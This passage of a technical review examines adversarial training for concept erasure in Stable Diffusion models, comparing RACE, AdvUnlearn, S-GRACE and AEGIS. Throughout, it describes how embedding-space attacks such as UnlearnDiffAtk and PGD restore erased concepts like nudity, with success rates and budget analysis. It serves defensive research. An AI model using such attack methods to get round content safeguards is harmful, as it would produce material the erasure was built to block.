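The losses look different, but under ideal conditions they lead the attack in the same direction. Assume that the pictures are a fair sample of what the original model draws for $c$, and that the original is a perfect denoiser. Its prediction $\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c)$ is then the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced $z_t$. Expanding the square gives

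$$\ell_{den}(\theta, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| n - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2 \,\right] + \ell_{match}(\theta, c')$$

The cross term vanishes because the deviation of $n$ from its mean averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't contain $c'$, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to $c'$.

This holds only for the averages. In a single sample, the target $n$ contains random detail that no model could predict from $z_t$, and this detail adds noise to the gradient of $\ell_{den}$. In the target of $\ell_{match}$, this detail is already averaged out. Prediction matching should therefore work better with few samples, although none of these papers compares the two losses directly.

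### Noisy images without reference pictures

RACE does not need images of the concept because it makes its noisy latents the way ESD does, by partly denoising pure noise. Yin and colleagues describe the same procedure for AdvUnlearn.

These partial runs take up much of the computing time. With a 50-step sampler, a run that stops at a random timestep takes about 25 denoising steps on average, whereas the attack gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. AdvUnlearn generates a new latent at every attack step, while RACE avoids most of this work by generating one latent per attack and reusing it. Yin and colleagues measured 950 minutes for AdvUnlearn to find 800 adversarial embeddings and 30 minutes for RACE to find 1,000. With 30 attack steps for AdvUnlearn and 10 for RACE, this is about 2.4 seconds per step for AdvUnlearn and 0.18 for RACE. Some of the gap also comes from AdvUnlearn's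 backpropagation through the text encoder.

It also matters which model generates the latent. S-GRACE, the erasure method of Yin and colleagues, uses the frozen original model, so a latent at a low timestep already contains the outline of the concept. Kim and colleagues used the erased model with the plain prompt when they tested single timesteps. An erased model tends to steer the image away from the concept when given such a prompt, so its latents may contain little of the concept.

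Generated latents also cause a problem for the denoising loss. When a developer adds noise to a real picture, the target $n$ is known exactly. The published algorithms for RACE and S-GRACE use no real picture, and appear to take the sampler's starting noise as the target. After many denoising steps, the noise left in the latent no longer matches the starting noise, so the target becomes less accurate as $t$ gets lower. Prediction matching avoids this because the original model computes its target from the latent itself. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues measure how much this mismatch matters.

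### Estimating the average from samples

For the denoising loss, the standard estimate draws $M$ pairs of noise and timestep and averages the errors:

$$\hat\ell_{den} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\| n^{(i)} - \Phi_\theta\big(z_t^{(i)}, t^{(i)}, c'\big) \right\|_2^2$$

With real pictures, this estimate is correct on average for any $M$, and it varies less as $M$ grows. A large $M$ is less practical for an attack than for a classifier, because a classifier computes the loss once per label, while an attack recomputes the loss and its gradient at every step.

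AdvUnlearn uses $M = 1$ but draws a new sample at each step, so errors in individual gradients partly cancel over its 30 steps. RACE also uses $M = 1$ but keeps the same noise and timestep throughout the attack, so the optimised input may fit that one noisy latent without representing the concept in general. This single-timestep attack still takes ten gradient steps, unlike a single-step attack, which takes only one. RACE draws a new timestep for every weight update, so training still covers the full range of timesteps.

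### One timestep is enough to restore a concept

Diffusion Classifier can label images from a single timestep, which gave Kim and colleagues a reason to expect that one timestep would also work for the attack. But labelling is easier because it only requires ranking a few candidates, all of which can be compared using the same noise, while an attack needs a useful gradient for thousands of numbers.

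They tested the idea on an ESD model with nudity erased, using the 142 nudity prompts from I2P. They chose timesteps $t^*$ at intervals of 100 between 1 and 1,000. For each one, they denoised from $t = 1000$ to $t^*$ with the ordinary embedding $c$, ran PGD on the text embedding only at $t^*$, and used the perturbed embedding $c + \delta$ for the remaining steps. The attack brought nudity back, and its success rate rose as $t^*$ increased beyond 500. It also restored Van Gogh's style and churches in models from which ESD had erased them.

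This shows that an attack at one timestep can find a harmful embedding. The trend is harder to interpret, because $t^*$ sets both the timestep at which the attack searches and the timestep from which the perturbed embedding is used. At $t^* = 900$ the embedding is used for nine tenths of the noise range, and at $t^* = 100$ only for the last tenth, after the image has largely taken shape. The success rate could therefore rise with $t^*$ even if every search found an equally good embedding. Applying each embedding from $t = 1000$ onwards would separate the two effects.

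The experiment also doesn't show how much weaker an attack is when it uses only one timestep, since Kim and colleagues didn't run a multi-timestep attack on the same model.

### How much the samples matter

Yin and colleagues ran that comparison. They partly erased three concepts with ESD, using 100 updates for Van Gogh and 500 each for nudity and church. They then attacked these models in four ways, with ten gradient steps each:

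- "Full" draws ten timesteps with the same noise at every step and then draws again for the next step, which makes 100 samples. The group cites earlier evidence that ten timesteps give nearly the same result as the exact loss.
- "Few" draws one new sample per step, which makes ten in total.
- "Single" keeps one sample for all ten steps, as RACE does.
- "Single + SG" is "Single" plus a semantic term that Yin and colleagues introduce.

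For each concept, every method produced 100 adversarial embeddings and one image from each. The table gives the CLIP score between these images and a description such as "an image of a church". The last column compares the images with those from "Full".

| Attack | Samples | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church | Average CLIP score | Similarity to "Full" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 | 26.22 | – |
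| Few | 10 | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 | 24.97 | 0.6435 |
| Single | 1 | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 | 23.79 | 0.6063 |
| Single + SG | 1 | 26.69 | 23.42 | 24.08 | 24.73 | 0.6136 |

(Yin and colleagues call the last measure a cosine distance, but they treat higher values as better, so it must be a similarity.)

On average, embeddings represent the concept less well when the attack uses fewer samples, as the theory predicts, but the effect differs between concepts. For Van Gogh, ten samples did as well as 100, and the score fell only when the attack reused a single sample. For nudity, most of the drop in score had already occurred at ten samples. A sample count that works for a painter's style may therefore be too low for nudity.

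Yin and colleagues don't report scores for the same models without an attack, so we can't tell what share of the lost concept each attack recovered. They present "Few" as AdvUnlearn's approach, but "Few" minimises the denoising loss in ten steps, while AdvUnlearn matches predictions over 30. If matching predictions does produce less noisy gradients, AdvUnlearn's own embeddings may be better than those from "Few".

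### The semantic term

To improve the single-sample attack without more samples, Yin and colleagues add a term that keeps the adversarial embedding close in meaning to the concept:

$$\ell_{SG}(\theta, c') = \| n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c') \|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(T(c), T(c'))\big)$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are token embeddings, $T$ is the frozen original text encoder, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the term. The term needs no extra latents or passes through the denoiser.

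In the sampling study, the term closed about 80% of the gap in average CLIP score between "Single" and "Few", but only about 20% of the gap in similarity to "Full". The first figure probably overstates the benefit, because the term rewards similarity as measured by one CLIP encoder and the score measures similarity with another CLIP model. Adding the term to "Few" also improved the CLIP score but not similarity to "Full". For nudity, the CLIP score rose from 23.35 to 24.00, while similarity to "Full" fell from 0.5969 to 0.5883. The term seems to pull the search towards the concept's name, which helps when the gradient is very noisy but distorts the search when the gradient is better.

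Its effect on the finished model is much larger. In a further test, Yin and colleagues erased nudity with different values of $\lambda$ and attacked the results with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100.00% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| S-GRACE, $\lambda = 0$ | 73.94% | 13.36 | 31.23 |
| S-GRACE, $\lambda = 0.1$ (default) | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
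| S-GRACE, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 37.32% | 11.98 | 30.97 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that, without semantic guidance, the embeddings miss the target concept, so the outer step can't remove it completely. They attribute the weaker result at $\lambda = 0.5$ to excessive guidance, which also lowers the quality of the embeddings.

### What follows for weak inner attacks

Not every method with a one-sample attack fails as badly as S-GRACE does at $\lambda = 0$. RACE's attack also uses one sample and has no semantic term, yet RACE lowers the ASR for nudity from 80% to 47%.

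Part of the explanation is probably the outer step of S-GRACE, which trains the text encoder without involving the denoiser. Leaving aside a term that protects 16 harmless prompts, it minimises this loss, averaged over a batch of adversarial embeddings:

$$\big[1 + \mathrm{sim}(T(c),\, T_\theta(c'))\big] + \alpha\,\big[1 - \mathrm{sim}(T(c'),\, T_\theta(c'))\big]$$

The first bracket pushes the trained encoder's output for $c'$ away from the concept. The second keeps that output near the original encoder's, so that the concept turns into something related instead of nonsense.

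If the attack returns an embedding that has little to do with nudity, the first bracket is already small and the second favours leaving the encoder as it is, so training changes very little. This fits the figures for $\lambda = 0$, where the CLIP score is almost the same as the unedited model's and most attacks still succeed.

The semantic term prevents this because it raises the similarity between $T(c)$ and $T(c')$, which is almost exactly the quantity that the outer step lowers. So the fall from 73.94% to 12.68% may be due as much to this match between the two losses as to a better attack. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the match may be too close, so that the embedding stays near the concept's name and the model learns little about less obvious inputs.

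Bad embeddings do less harm in RACE. It starts from a model that ESD has erased, and its outer loss always uses a target computed from the concept's name. A poor embedding therefore reduces the gain from adversarial training but doesn't undo the original erasure. RACE also runs thousands of attacks, each with a new timestep, whereas S-GRACE uses only 32 embeddings in total, spread over four rounds.

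We should therefore expect a weak attack to reduce robustness in general, but the 61-point difference in the ablation is a poor guide to the size of the reduction. A better test would keep the outer step the same and train with "Single", "Few" and "Full" in turn, without the semantic term. The sampling study measures only the embeddings, and Yin and colleagues don't train models on each kind to compare them.

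It is also difficult to judge an attack during training, because a poor embedding can mean either that the concept has already been erased or that the attack failed to find it. Yin and colleagues generated an image from each of the 32 embeddings in their full method. For Van Gogh and church, later embeddings represented the concept poorly because the first two rounds had almost completely erased it, and the finished models were robust. For violence and illegal activity, embeddings missed the concept in every round, and UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 37.62% and 73.47% of cases respectively. A weak late attack is therefore reassuring only if earlier attacks found the concept.

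### Searching for the target

The attacks described so far search for an input to the erased model. *AEGIS* also searches for the target that the erased model should produce.

The motivation is that one word may represent a concept badly. AEGIS compared noise predictions at the last timestep for "nudity" and four related words. The original model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for the first two words moved substantially, but the other three changed little. AEGIS suggests that adversarial prompts lie near the centre of the whole group, which stays largely intact when one word is erased.

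AEGIS therefore replaces the concept's name in the ESD target with an optimised embedding $c'$.

The search for $c'$ minimises two distances at once:

$$\| \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c') - \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2 + \| \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c') - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2$$

The first distance is to the edited model's current prediction for the concept, and the second is to the original model's prediction. The full method also runs an input search like AdvUnlearn's. To save time, each search takes one signed gradient step per training pass and continues from its previous result.

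In the team's own tests on nudity erasure, the choice of target mattered more than the inner attack on the input. UnlearnDiffAtk had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.05% against a nudity-erased ESD model. Adding an adversarial input search lowered the ASR to 64.79%, adding a target search lowered it to 26.06%, and adding both lowered it to 5.63%. Removing the target search from the full method raised its ASR from 8.45% to 52.11%.

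Why it works is less clear. If the search could reach any prediction, its minimum would lie halfway between the two predictions in the loss. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model would then settle only one third as far beyond the empty-prompt prediction as ESD's target does, so a perfect search would erase the concept's name less strongly than plain ESD. The real search can adjust only one token embedding, so it presumably doesn't reach that midpoint. Still, the loss alone doesn't lead to the centre of a group of related words, and the team's explanation remains a hypothesis.

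AEGIS also protects other concepts without a retain set. It penalises the distance between the edited and original weights, but only when an erasure update would increase that distance. At full strength, this correction removes the part of the update that moves the weights further away. The correction starts at zero and increases during training. Fixing it at full strength from the start raised the ASR from 8.45% to 14.08%.

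The results that *AEGIS* lists for AdvUnlearn seem to combine two versions of the method. The ASR of 64.79% belongs to the version that edits the denoiser, while the FID of 19.34 matches what Zhang and colleagues report for the version that edits the text encoder. The next table compares AEGIS with the stronger text-encoder version, using UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack. Both sources report the same ASR for ESD on all three concepts, which suggests similar test conditions.

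| Erased concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 8.45% |
| Van Gogh | 36% | 2% | 12% |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 6% |

AEGIS has the advantage only for nudity, and its result there depends on the underlying model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and filtered training data, the ASR was 26.76%. AEGIS suggests that concepts are harder to remove from the newer model because they are more entangled.

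## How large the perturbation may be

The perturbation budget limits how far an inner attack can move in the direction set by the loss. If the budget is too small, the attack misses inputs that still produce the concept. If it is too large, the attack reaches inputs that represent other concepts, and the outer step erases those as well.

In image classification, the perturbation budget has a clear rationale. It limits the change to each pixel, to approximate the changes a person wouldn't notice. If a picture of a cat still looks the same after the change, "cat" is still the right label, so the defender can require that label for every input within the limit.

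This reasoning doesn't apply to prompts, because someone who wants a forbidden image has nobody to deceive. The prompt doesn't have to resemble the word "nudity", and the strings that UnlearnDiffAtk produces look odd to any reader but still work. A more suitable standard would be the set of inputs that make the original model draw the concept. That standard is imperfect, because the edit may change which inputs produce the concept, and impractical, because checking a single input means generating images from it. Developers therefore use simpler limits on the search.

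### Four ways to limit a search

| Limit | Example | How far the attack can go |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | RACE | 0.1 in each coordinate of the text embedding |
| Number of tokens | UnlearnDiffAtk | Any five tokens for nudity, any three for styles and objects |
| Steps times step size | AdvUnlearn | 0.03 in each coordinate from a random start, if it uses the gradient's sign |
| None | Textual inversion | Wherever the optimiser ends up |

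A token limit restricts the attacker but does not limit how much a prompt's meaning can change, because one added word can turn the prompt into a request for something else.

AdvUnlearn limits the change in each coordinate of a token embedding to 0.03. Changing all 768 coordinates by that much gives a perturbation of length $0.03\sqrt{768} \approx 0.83$, which is two to three times as long as a typical token embedding. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) measured the token embeddings in CLIP's encoder and found lengths of about 0.25 to 0.45. The perturbation would reach 0.83 only if the gradient's sign in each coordinate stayed the same for all 30 steps. If the signs flipped at random, its length would be only about 0.15.

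The scale of the random start may matter more than the step count or step size. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm specifies only that the start is random. If its coordinates came from a standard normal distribution, the vector would be about 27.7 long, at least 60 times the length of a real token embedding, and 30 steps would barely change it. If the start were as short as a real token embedding, 30 steps of the same size could replace it entirely. The two cases amount to different threat models.

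With no limit, the search tends to drift far from the vocabulary. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that textual inversion often produces embeddings with norms above 20, and traced the resulting loss of prompt detail to the encoder's design. Each layer normalises its input before computing an update, which limits the update's size however long the vector is. A very long vector therefore hardly changes from layer to layer and picks up little about its position or the surrounding words. The image then shows the learned subject but may omit the style or background in the prompt.

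This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to generate the subject, but it suggests that distance is a poor way to limit perturbations of token embeddings. Once an embedding reaches a certain length, making it longer changes little of what the encoder computes, whereas changing its direction can still change the meaning.

Searches without a stated limit also differ enormously in range. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) runs textual inversion for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. With an optimiser like Adam, each step moves a coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate, so the whole search can move it by about 0.002. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) attacks text embeddings with a learning rate of 0.1. It passes 50 times over 100 images in batches of 16, so it takes over 300 steps and could move each coordinate by more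 than 30. Coordinates are larger after the text encoder than before it, where textual inversion works, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

Even a wide search can fail to find an embedding that restores the concept. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unedited, so the denoiser should still respond to the concept's original text embedding. But when *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* attacked AdvUnlearn with a wide search, the success rate was not necessarily higher than against methods that edit the denoiser.

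### The geometry of RACE's bound

RACE's norm bound, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1$, confines the attack to a box around the text embedding of the concept's name. The attack starts at a random point in this box and takes ten signed steps of 0.025. Eight steps are enough to cross the box, so its size, rather than the number of steps, limits the attack. In AdvUnlearn, the number of steps is the limit instead.

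The box has $77 \times 768 = 59{,}136$ dimensions, and small changes in that many coordinates add up. The longest possible shifts, for the whole embedding and for one of its 77 positions, are

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le 0.1\sqrt{59{,}136} \approx 24.3, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le 0.1\sqrt{768} \approx 2.77$$

The random start alone has an average length of about 14, more than half the maximum.

Whether 2.77 is a lot depends on the length of the vectors it perturbs, which Kim and colleagues do not report, but the architecture allows a rough estimate. The encoder's last operation is a layer normalisation. It first gives the 768 numbers at each position a mean of zero and a variance of one, so each vector has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. It then applies a learned scale and shift, so the real lengths in Stable Diffusion 1.4 will differ somewhat. On this estimate, the attack can move each vector by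 about a tenth of its length and turn it by at most 6 degrees.

A change of at most 0.1 per coordinate is probably too small to reach another word. The shift reaches its full length of 2.77 only if every coordinate changes by exactly 0.1, and differences between real words are less even. If the coordinates of a difference follow a bell curve, the largest of the 768 is a little over three times the typical size, so the difference fits in the box only if its length is below about 0.8, or 3% of the vector's length. RACE's keyword experiment agrees with this. Erasing "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" separately still reduced the share of plain prompts that produced nudity, but it should have added little if the box around "nudity" had already contained those words.

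Most of the positions the box covers hold no word. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that the denoiser's cross-attention reads all 77 positions, however short the prompt. If the concept's name takes one token, the other positions hold a start marker, an end marker and 74 padding tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads with copies of the end marker, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that the encoder's vectors for the end marker and the padding are nearly identical. RACE's attack can push each of these 75 vectors in a different direction, which a real prompt could hardly do. They account for over 97% of the squared length of the largest shift the box allows.

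### RACE's test of three bounds

Kim and colleagues chose the bound after testing their attack with three values and two step counts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Row label | 10 steps: 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 steps: 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-VanGogh | 88% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| RACE-Nudity | 94% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| RACE-Violence | 96% | 98% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
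| RACE-Illegal | 92% | 97% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| RACE-Church | 70% | 86% | 90% | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| RACE-GolfBall | 74% | 82% | 96% | 32% | 56% | 74% |
| RACE-Parachute | 60% | 68% | 88% | 56% | 76% | 90% |

Kim and colleagues do not make clear which models these rows describe. Elsewhere in the paper, "RACE-Nudity" means a model that has already gone through RACE training. If it means that here too, the attack used in RACE training still succeeds against the finished nudity model 96% of the time, so the training has not made the model robust even to perturbations within the bound it trained on. The rows may instead show RACE's attack on models that only ESD has edited. That reading makes more sense for choosing attack settings before training, and it agrees better with UnlearnDiffAtk's 4% success rate against the finished Van Gogh model.

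The golf-ball row probably contains a copying error. Its three values for 10 steps are identical to the church values for 20 steps. If they were correct, doubling the steps would have cut the success rate at a bound of 0.1 from 82% to 56%, and a longer search should not be that much weaker.

Without the golf-ball row, the table supports the choice of ten steps reasonably well. At a bound of 0.1, doubling the steps changes the success rate by at most 8 points, and lowers it for the church. We would expect this because the attack can already cross the box in eight steps.

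The evidence on the bound itself is weaker. Kim and colleagues call the advantage of 0.2 over 0.1 marginal. That is true for nudity, where even an attack bounded at 0.05 succeeds 94% of the time, but for the parachute, going from 0.1 to 0.2 at ten steps raises the success rate by 20 points. They prefer 0.1 because a stronger attack might harm image quality, but they report no model trained with 0.2 or 0.05. The table gives the attack's success rate at each bound, but not how robust a model trained at that bound would be or how much the training would damage it.

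No published study seems to compare erased models trained at different norm bounds. Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but varied the number of adversarial embeddings instead of their distance from the concept. Raising the number to 16 made the model more robust but made ordinary images worse. They explain that more embeddings cover more of the concept's space but also distort more of what lies outside it. A larger norm bound might involve the same trade-off.

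### What the outer step does with the box

RACE's outer step uses the same target throughout the box because only the trained model receives the perturbed embedding. The loss is therefore lowest when the model makes the same prediction everywhere in the box, so training makes its predictions vary less with the text embedding near the concept's name.

If the frozen model also received $c + \delta$, the target would vary across the box, and training would push each point away from whatever the original model predicts there. This variant gave worse images than RACE in the test of the two branches. Both adversarial variants damage image quality more than plain ESD, which has an FID of 18.88 after erasing nudity, against 25.16 for RACE. Kim and colleagues label the variant with the symbol for ESD's own loss, which could wrongly suggest that RACE improves on ESD's image quality.

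### What the same bound did to seven concepts

Kim and colleagues used the bound of 0.1 for every concept. The table shows the ASR of UnlearnDiffAtk and the FID before and after RACE training.

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
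| Illegal act | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |

For Van Gogh, the ASR fell by 32 points while FID rose by only 1.5. For nudity, the ASR fell by about as much, but FID rose by 6.3. For violence, FID rose even more, and the ASR fell by only 11 points. So the same numerical bound can have very different effects on different concepts, and a value that works well for a painter's style may not work well for nudity.

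Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. Erasing a style changes only the cross-attention weights, while the other erasures change the rest of the denoiser. Some concepts may also overlap with their neighbours in the model more than others do. Their data can't separate these explanations, because they never edited the same set of weights for both a style and another kind of concept.

They also measured the damage to specific objects by generating 5,000 images with prompts such as "an image of a church" and counting how often a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the object. Accuracy on the classes that were not erased fell from 57% under ESD to 53% under RACE in the church-erased model, from 45% to 35% in the golf-ball model, and from 57% to 41% in the parachute model. Kim and colleagues call this a slight decrement, but the parachute model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy under ESD.

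They attribute the loss to RACE's targeting of the whole neighbourhood, which may include nearby concepts. This is doubtful, because if the box around "nudity" is too small to contain "nude", the box around "parachute" is unlikely to contain "church" or "golf ball". The damage more likely spreads through the weights, which all prompts share. This would also explain how RACE can protect against attack prompts outside the box. If so, shrinking the box might not confine the damage, and the retain set or the choice of weights may matter more.

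Limiting the change in the weights did not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues penalized the distance between the edited and original weights. FID improved only from 25.16 to 24.42, but the ASR of UnlearnDiffAtk rose from 47% to 62%. The penalty removed almost half of the robustness that RACE had gained over ESD and reversed about an eighth of the loss in FID.

### How far a concept extends

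A good budget would match the region in which the model still generates the concept. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, probed this region in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "nudity", "a photo of Church" and "a photo of Cassette Player" and checking whether the images still showed the concept. Noise-based probing, described in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), instead adds noise to the image latents during generation.

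| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity: unsafe images | 100 | 100 | 91 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Nudity: exposed body parts | 779 | 779 | 505 | 174 | 10 | 2 |
| Church: among classifier's top five (%) | 100 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Cassette player: among classifier's top five (%) | 97 | 100 | 74 | 37 | 8 | 0 |

The concepts remain mostly intact at a noise ratio of 0.3 and largely disappear by 0.8. The number of body parts is 779 both without noise and at a ratio of 0.1. Even weak noise should change a few images, so one of these entries may be a copy of the other.

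Pham and colleagues do not define the noise ratio, and they describe the noise in one place as added to the prompt's embedding and in another as added to the concept's token embedding. They probably added it after the encoder, unless they scaled it to match the token embeddings. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a length of about 8.3 per position. Before the encoder, that would be many times the length of a token embedding, which is 0.25 to 0.45, and the concept could hardly survive in 91 images. After the encoder, the noise would be less than a third of the estimated length of the output vector.

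If this reading is right, nudity extends about three times as far from its name as RACE's box does, at least in random directions. This doesn't show that RACE's bound should be three times larger. Random noise rarely points towards another concept, but an attack chooses its direction, so it could use a shift of 8.3, which is harmless on average, to turn "nudity" into something unrelated. The test therefore probably overstates how far a concept extends in the directions that an inner attack explores. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a box of 0.1 covers the whole concept.

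Pham and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a sweep of the perturbation size in a trained model, although it involves no attack. They used UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which computes new cross-attention weights directly, without gradient training. Before the edit, they mixed the embedding of each target name with embeddings of related phrases, such as "a man" for a male actor. They erased ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate how closely the generated faces matched the real people. The rating should be low for the erased celebrities and high for 15 others.

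| Share of related phrases in the mix | Rating, erased celebrities | Rating, other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain UCE) | 4.48 | 31.42 |
| 0.001 | 2.83 | 24.40 |
| 0.01 | 2.79 | 23.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.05 | 15.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.53 | 13.10 |

The smallest amount of mixing produced almost all the improvement in erasure. With more mixing, the rating of the erased celebrities hardly changed, while that of the other celebrities fell by almost half. Pham and colleagues argue that, in a space with so many dimensions, even a small share of another vector can overwhelm the target, and the edit then no longer targets the concept.

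They also tried random noise in place of the related phrases, with a share of 0.001. Erasure was about as good, at 2.85. The rating of the other celebrities rose to 36.95, above that of plain UCE. Moving towards related phrases may therefore do more harm than moving in a random direction, because the related phrases are entangled with other people. These results concern celebrities and an editing method without adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about RACE's bound.

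Pham and colleagues mainly propose covering a concept with realistic prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", instead of its name alone. They also tried this with AdvUnlearn when erasing five objects at once. When training used only the objects' names, the classifier listed the correct object among its top five guesses for 60.4% of the prompts about other objects. When training used prompts that placed the erased objects in varied scenes, this rose to 91.6%. Erasure weakened only slightly, with the erased object missing from the top five in 97.4% of images, down from 99.0%. The varied prompts covered more of the concept's range and did much less damage to other objects, so a single region around one word may be the wrong shape for a perturbation budget, whatever its size.

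## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The number of steps determines how carefully an inner attack searches within its budget. A multi-step attack (PGD) and a single-step attack (FGSM) lower the attack loss $\ell_{atk}$ with these updates:

$$\text{multi-step:}\quad \delta^{k+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{atk}(\theta, c+\delta^k))\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

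$$\text{single-step:}\quad \delta = \delta^0 - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{atk}(\theta, c+\delta^0))$$

Here $c+\delta$ is the concept's text with the perturbation either added to an embedding or prepended as a prefix, and $\Pi$ projects the updated perturbation back into the budget. The single-step attack uses only one gradient, so it usually needs a step about as large as the budget. The original FGSM starts at $\delta^0 = 0$ and uses $\alpha = \varepsilon$.

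### When one step is enough

Suppose the loss is linear inside the box $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$:

$$\ell_{atk}(\theta, c+\delta) = \ell_{atk}(\theta, c) + g \cdot \delta$$

Each coordinate then contributes $g_i \delta_i$ independently of the others, so the best choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is the FGSM step. It lowers the loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, and no further step can improve on it. The same corner is still the minimum if the gradient changes size inside the box but none of its coordinates changes sign, because the loss then falls steadily along each coordinate.

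Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how close an image classifier comes to this ideal. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image $x$ with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\eta \sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right]$$

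Gradient alignment equals one if the loss is linear in the box, and it is near zero if the gradients at neighbouring points are almost perpendicular.

The attack losses used in erasure are squared distances, so the linear approximation gets worse as the attack nears success. Near the minimum, the gradient shrinks and its coordinates change sign, but a signed step keeps its full size and overshoots. A single step should therefore work best with a small budget and an input that is still far from restoring the concept. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measure gradient alignment for their attacks, so it is unclear how often these conditions hold.

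### The bi-level argument

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) gives single-step training a more formal basis. It interprets single-step training as a bi-level problem in which the defender replaces the attacker's loss with a linear approximation. If we add a penalty for moving far from the starting point $\delta^0$, where the approximation is less reliable, the attacker solves

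$$\min_\delta \; g \cdot (\delta - \delta^0) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta - \delta^0\|_2^2$$

The solution is $\delta = \delta^0 - \alpha g$. Replacing $g$ with $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ gives the FGSM update. Zhang and colleagues cite this argument for the fast version of AdvUnlearn, which replaces the 30-step search with a single FGSM step.

The bi-level view also clarifies what the outer step leaves out by treating the perturbation as a constant. The full gradient of the defender's loss has two terms:

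$$\nabla_\theta \ell_u(\theta, \delta) + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta \ell_u(\theta, \delta)$$

Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the first term. With a signed step, a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so $d\delta/d\theta$ is zero almost everywhere and dropping the second term loses nothing. Fast-BAT, the bi-level paper's method, uses the raw gradient so that the second term remains. The paper reports over 1.5 points more robust accuracy in every setting it tested.

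This derivation explains the form of the single-step update, but it doesn't show that the linear approximation it assumes is accurate. A step that solves the linearized problem exactly can still miss the inputs that restore the concept.

### AdvUnlearn with 30 steps and with one

Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn to erase nudity with both versions of the attack:

| Attack steps | ASR | FID | Seconds per pass | Hours for 1,000 passes |
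|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 78.57 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 28.87% | 19.92 | 12.13 | 3.4 |

The single-step version is 6.5 times faster, far short of 30 times, because much of each pass has nothing to do with the attack. If the time is a fixed cost plus a cost per attack step, the two timings give

$$\frac{78.57 - 12.13}{29} \approx 2.3 \text{ seconds per step}, \qquad 12.13 - 2.3 \approx 9.8 \text{ seconds fixed}$$

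Two measurements can't confirm that the relationship is linear, but the timings by Yin and colleagues also imply about 2.4 seconds per step. The fixed time presumably covers the outer update, including the retain loss on five prompts. Zhang and colleagues write that a $K$-step attack makes training nearly $K$ times slower, but by this estimate 30 steps make it only about eight times slower.

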